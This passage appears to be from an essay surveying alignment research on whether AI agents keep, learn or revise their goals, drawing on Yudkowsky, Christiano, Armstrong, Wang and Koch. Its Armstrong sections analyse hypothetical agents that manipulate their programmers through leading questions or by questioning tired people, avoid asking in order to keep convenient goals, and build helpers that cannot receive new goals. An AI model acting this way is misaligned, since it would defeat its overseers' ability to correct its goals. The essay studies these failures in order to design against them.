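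A self-improving AI doesn't automatically correct errors in such properties. Yudkowsky contrasts these errors with faults such as having trouble understanding general relativity or crashing when shown a picture of a dolphin. The AI would probably repair those faults unprompted, because they interfere with almost any goal. Wanting the wrong product doesn't interfere with the AI's own goal, so the AI has no reason to repair it.

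An agent's approval of itself is therefore poor evidence that its goal is correct. Suppose an observer is 70% confident that the goal file is right, and the agent then inspects and approves itself. The agent would have approved whether its goal was right or wrong, so the observer should still be 70% confident. Approval is informative only if some faulty designs would have rejected themselves. If half of them would have, approval should raise the observer's confidence to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%.

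Yudkowsky thinks the same problem affects an agent's decision theory and its prior probabilities. A Bayesian agent wants its successors to have the same prior, updated on the evidence. If that prior makes it hand over its money to anyone who threatens a large enough disaster, however implausible the threat, the agent may never see this as a fault.

In a comment on the entry, Christiano agrees that these properties won't correct themselves but distinguishes two ways to get them right. Designers can work out the correct settings and build them in, or they can build a system that defers to people's judgement, including the judgements people would reach after more thought. Christiano prefers the second, partly because deferring to people about values already requires most of the same techniques. The AI would need provisional settings in the meantime, and these could lead to serious mistakes before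 anyone replaced them. Christiano doesn't find the known examples of such mistakes very convincing.

### Learning the goal from people

An agent that defers to people starts work before it knows exactly what it should want, so it can influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes how an agent might ask leading questions or question people when they are tired. It could also exploit the fact that people respond differently to different versions of the same dilemma. Many who would pull a lever to divert a train, killing one person to save others, would refuse to push someone in front of it.

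Armstrong illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives a 50% chance to each of two goals, one that values only cakes and another that values only deaths, at one point each. It can ask its programmers which goal is correct, and it will believe their answer. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the three deaths, because they have an expected score of 1.5 and the cake has an expected score of 0.5.

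| How the agent scores the future | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present mixture of values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have at the time | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have at the time, when it knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, asking leads to one cake half the time and three deaths the other half. Under the present mixture, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, so asking averages 1 and the agent prefers not to ask. This choice follows the realistic agent's rule of scoring the future by its current goal. That rule protects an agent that is certain of its goal, but here it stops the agent from learning what its goal should be.

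The second row removes that obstacle. The cake is now worth a full point if cakes turn out to be right, and the three deaths are worth three points if deaths turn out to be right. Asking is worth two points on average, so the agent asks.

But in the last row, the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking would commit it to a goal on which it can score only 1, so it avoids asking and keeps its mixed values. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would be very eager to ask and might give up something valuable for the answer.

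Armstrong's remedy resembles Awareness Reflection. For every possible goal u and every act a, the agent must satisfy

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

where C(u) means "u is the correct goal". In other words, no act may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give to any goal. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must then already be certain that cakes are right, so refusing to ask gains it nothing.

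An agent can meet this condition and still have a reason to avoid learning its correct goal. Suppose it can make three of one item or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. Someone is about to tell it that the correct goal is to make whichever is harder. The agent expects to score 1 if it hears this and 1.5 if it doesn't, so it avoids listening. The condition is still met, because the average probability of each goal stays at 50%. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are the easier item to make. He didn't know how to build such an agent, and thought the requirement might be too strong to be useful.

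These agents avoid free information, which ordinary decision theory treats as harmless. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives the standard result, I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. One condition of the theorem is that the agent's acts don't affect which state the world is in. Armstrong's agent violates this condition if "the correct goal" depends on the answers it gets, because asking then helps determine which goal is correct.

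Armstrong also describes a cruder agent that changes its goal on instruction and doesn't care whether the instruction comes. When it switches from u to v, its utility function becomes

v − E[v | it switches] + E[u | it doesn't switch]

If the agent expected 10 points under u and now expects 50 under v, its expected total after the switch is 50 − 50 + 10, or 10 points, so it gains nothing by encouraging the switch or preventing it.

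The agent also doesn't care about the goal it will have later. If it knows it will care about a garden tomorrow, it will pave over the garden today for the slightest gain under its present goal. Like the agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button, it might also build helpers that can't receive new goals. Even an agent that accepts every instruction perfectly will adopt a bad goal if the instruction is bad, which Armstrong regards as the larger problem.

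### Reflection that judges its own result

People's answers may be inconsistent or poorly considered, so some proposals use the values people would reach after reflection. In one version, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person revises their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree and the person no longer wants to change either.

Armstrong objects in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that this stopping point is self-referential. A person's starting values influence the process, but the only test for finishing is whether someone holding the final values would approve of them, so a process that goes badly wrong can still pass.

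Errors also tend to end reflection too soon. Suppose someone is trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with protecting individual freedom. If they accidentally drop one of these values, the conflict disappears and they have no reason to bring the value back. If a person starts with ten values, and each remaining value has a 1% chance of being permanently lost in each round of reflection, they will have fewer than four left on average after 100 rounds, though the values that remain may be perfectly consistent.

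Armstrong suggests several responses, including reducing errors, specifying most of the values beforehand, staying close to the starting point, and learning to recognise bad stopping points. Staying close would prevent many disasters, but it would also prevent some moral progress. As another safeguard, a commenter suggests that resolving an inconsistency should never make a person's morality simpler. Another replies that simplification is sometimes an improvement. Someone who abandons separate moral rules for people of different races has a simpler and better morality.

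Other commenters question whether values need an endpoint. Human societies have never reached one, and their values may keep changing with their circumstances. On this view, designers should ask what process of change people would want, rather than what final values it should produce. Armstrong answers that an inconsistent morality is unstable in a self-improving system. That seems right if the system tries to remove its inconsistencies, but a designer would then have to decide whether it should do so.

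### Goals shaped by experience

Pei Wang, a researcher in artificial general intelligence, rejects the idea that a designer can fix an intelligent system's goals. In a 2012 exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his view, an intelligent system uses its current beliefs to derive new goals from its original ones. Because those beliefs are incomplete, the new goals may conflict with the original ones and may eventually influence the system's behavior more than the original ones do.

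Pei Wang's *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* proposes that a system should have many separately specified goals, some precise and fully achievable, others vague and only partly achievable. Wang thinks such a system would be made safe mostly through education, by controlling its experience, especially early on. Wang expects researchers to learn how to do this by working with simple systems, but doesn't think even good education can guarantee safety.

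Muehlhauser agreed that a system's intermediate goals will change with experience, but argued that an advanced system will have reasons to preserve its final goals. An agent that wants paperclips may stop wanting a particular factory when it finds a better way to make them, but it won't want to stop wanting paperclips.

This reply works for an agent that has a separate final goal and judges changes by it. Wang's system may have no such goal. Its priorities shift through ordinary operation, without the system ever deciding whether to accept a new goal. Muehlhauser could respond that a sufficiently capable system would notice the shift and stop it. But some part of the system would need to have kept the original goal and enough control to enforce it, and Wang doubts that one would.

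Wang also pointed out that a fixed goal doesn't guarantee good results, since a system can do harm through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. And people would have to agree on the goal, which they seldom do. These are fair objections to the view that writing down a goal is enough, but they don't show that education would work better. Children respond to education partly because of the dispositions they are born with. No upbringing would make a person as self-sacrificing as a worker ant, and an AI might have dispositions that are stranger and harder to change. If Wang is right that nobody can fix a system's goals in advance, that could be a reason to worry more about building such a system.

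### What can authorise a new criterion

Wang's system changes its goals, but it is less clear that it *justifies* the changes. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes between a system's rules, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria that select or evaluate the changes. A system may change a local rule (such as a learned response), the way it learns, or the criterion itself.

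Koch finds no uncontroversial example of this last kind in current AI. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on criteria that people supply. A company that retrains a model on people's ratings is modifying it from outside. One could count the model and the training process as a single system, but Koch warns that doing so doesn't give the original model any new ability to modify itself.

A system that did revise its own criterion would face what Koch calls the evaluative lock. Suppose it replaces criterion N₁ with N₂. If N₁ justifies the change, the system still relies on its old criterion. If something else justifies it, the system has a further criterion, and somebody has to state what it is and how it relates to N₁.

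A criterion can also change without a decision to adopt the new one. Koch mentions gradual influence from the environment, which fits Wang's account. A system might instead commit itself to an experience that it knows will change its preferences in unpredictable ways. Or it might try the new criterion on an isolated copy, which would give it better evidence, though it would still judge the results by the old criterion.

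Like Perrier's argument, Koch's requires a criterion to stay fixed only during each evaluation, not forever.

Suppose the agent's goal file specifies a product of 12, and its owner now asks for 15. If the agent judges changes only by the payoffs in the file, it refuses, because writing 3 and 5 would cost $1,000. If it agrees because the owner asked, its criterion must already have included "do what the owner wants", and the number in the file was only a guess at what the owner wanted. With this indirect criterion, the agent can justify a change that it would reject based on the payoffs alone.

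The owner might then ask the agent to obey someone else from now on. The agent can justify this change too, because its owner wants it. But after the change, the first owner's wishes no longer count. If the first owner regrets the request, only the new owner can authorise the agent to change back.
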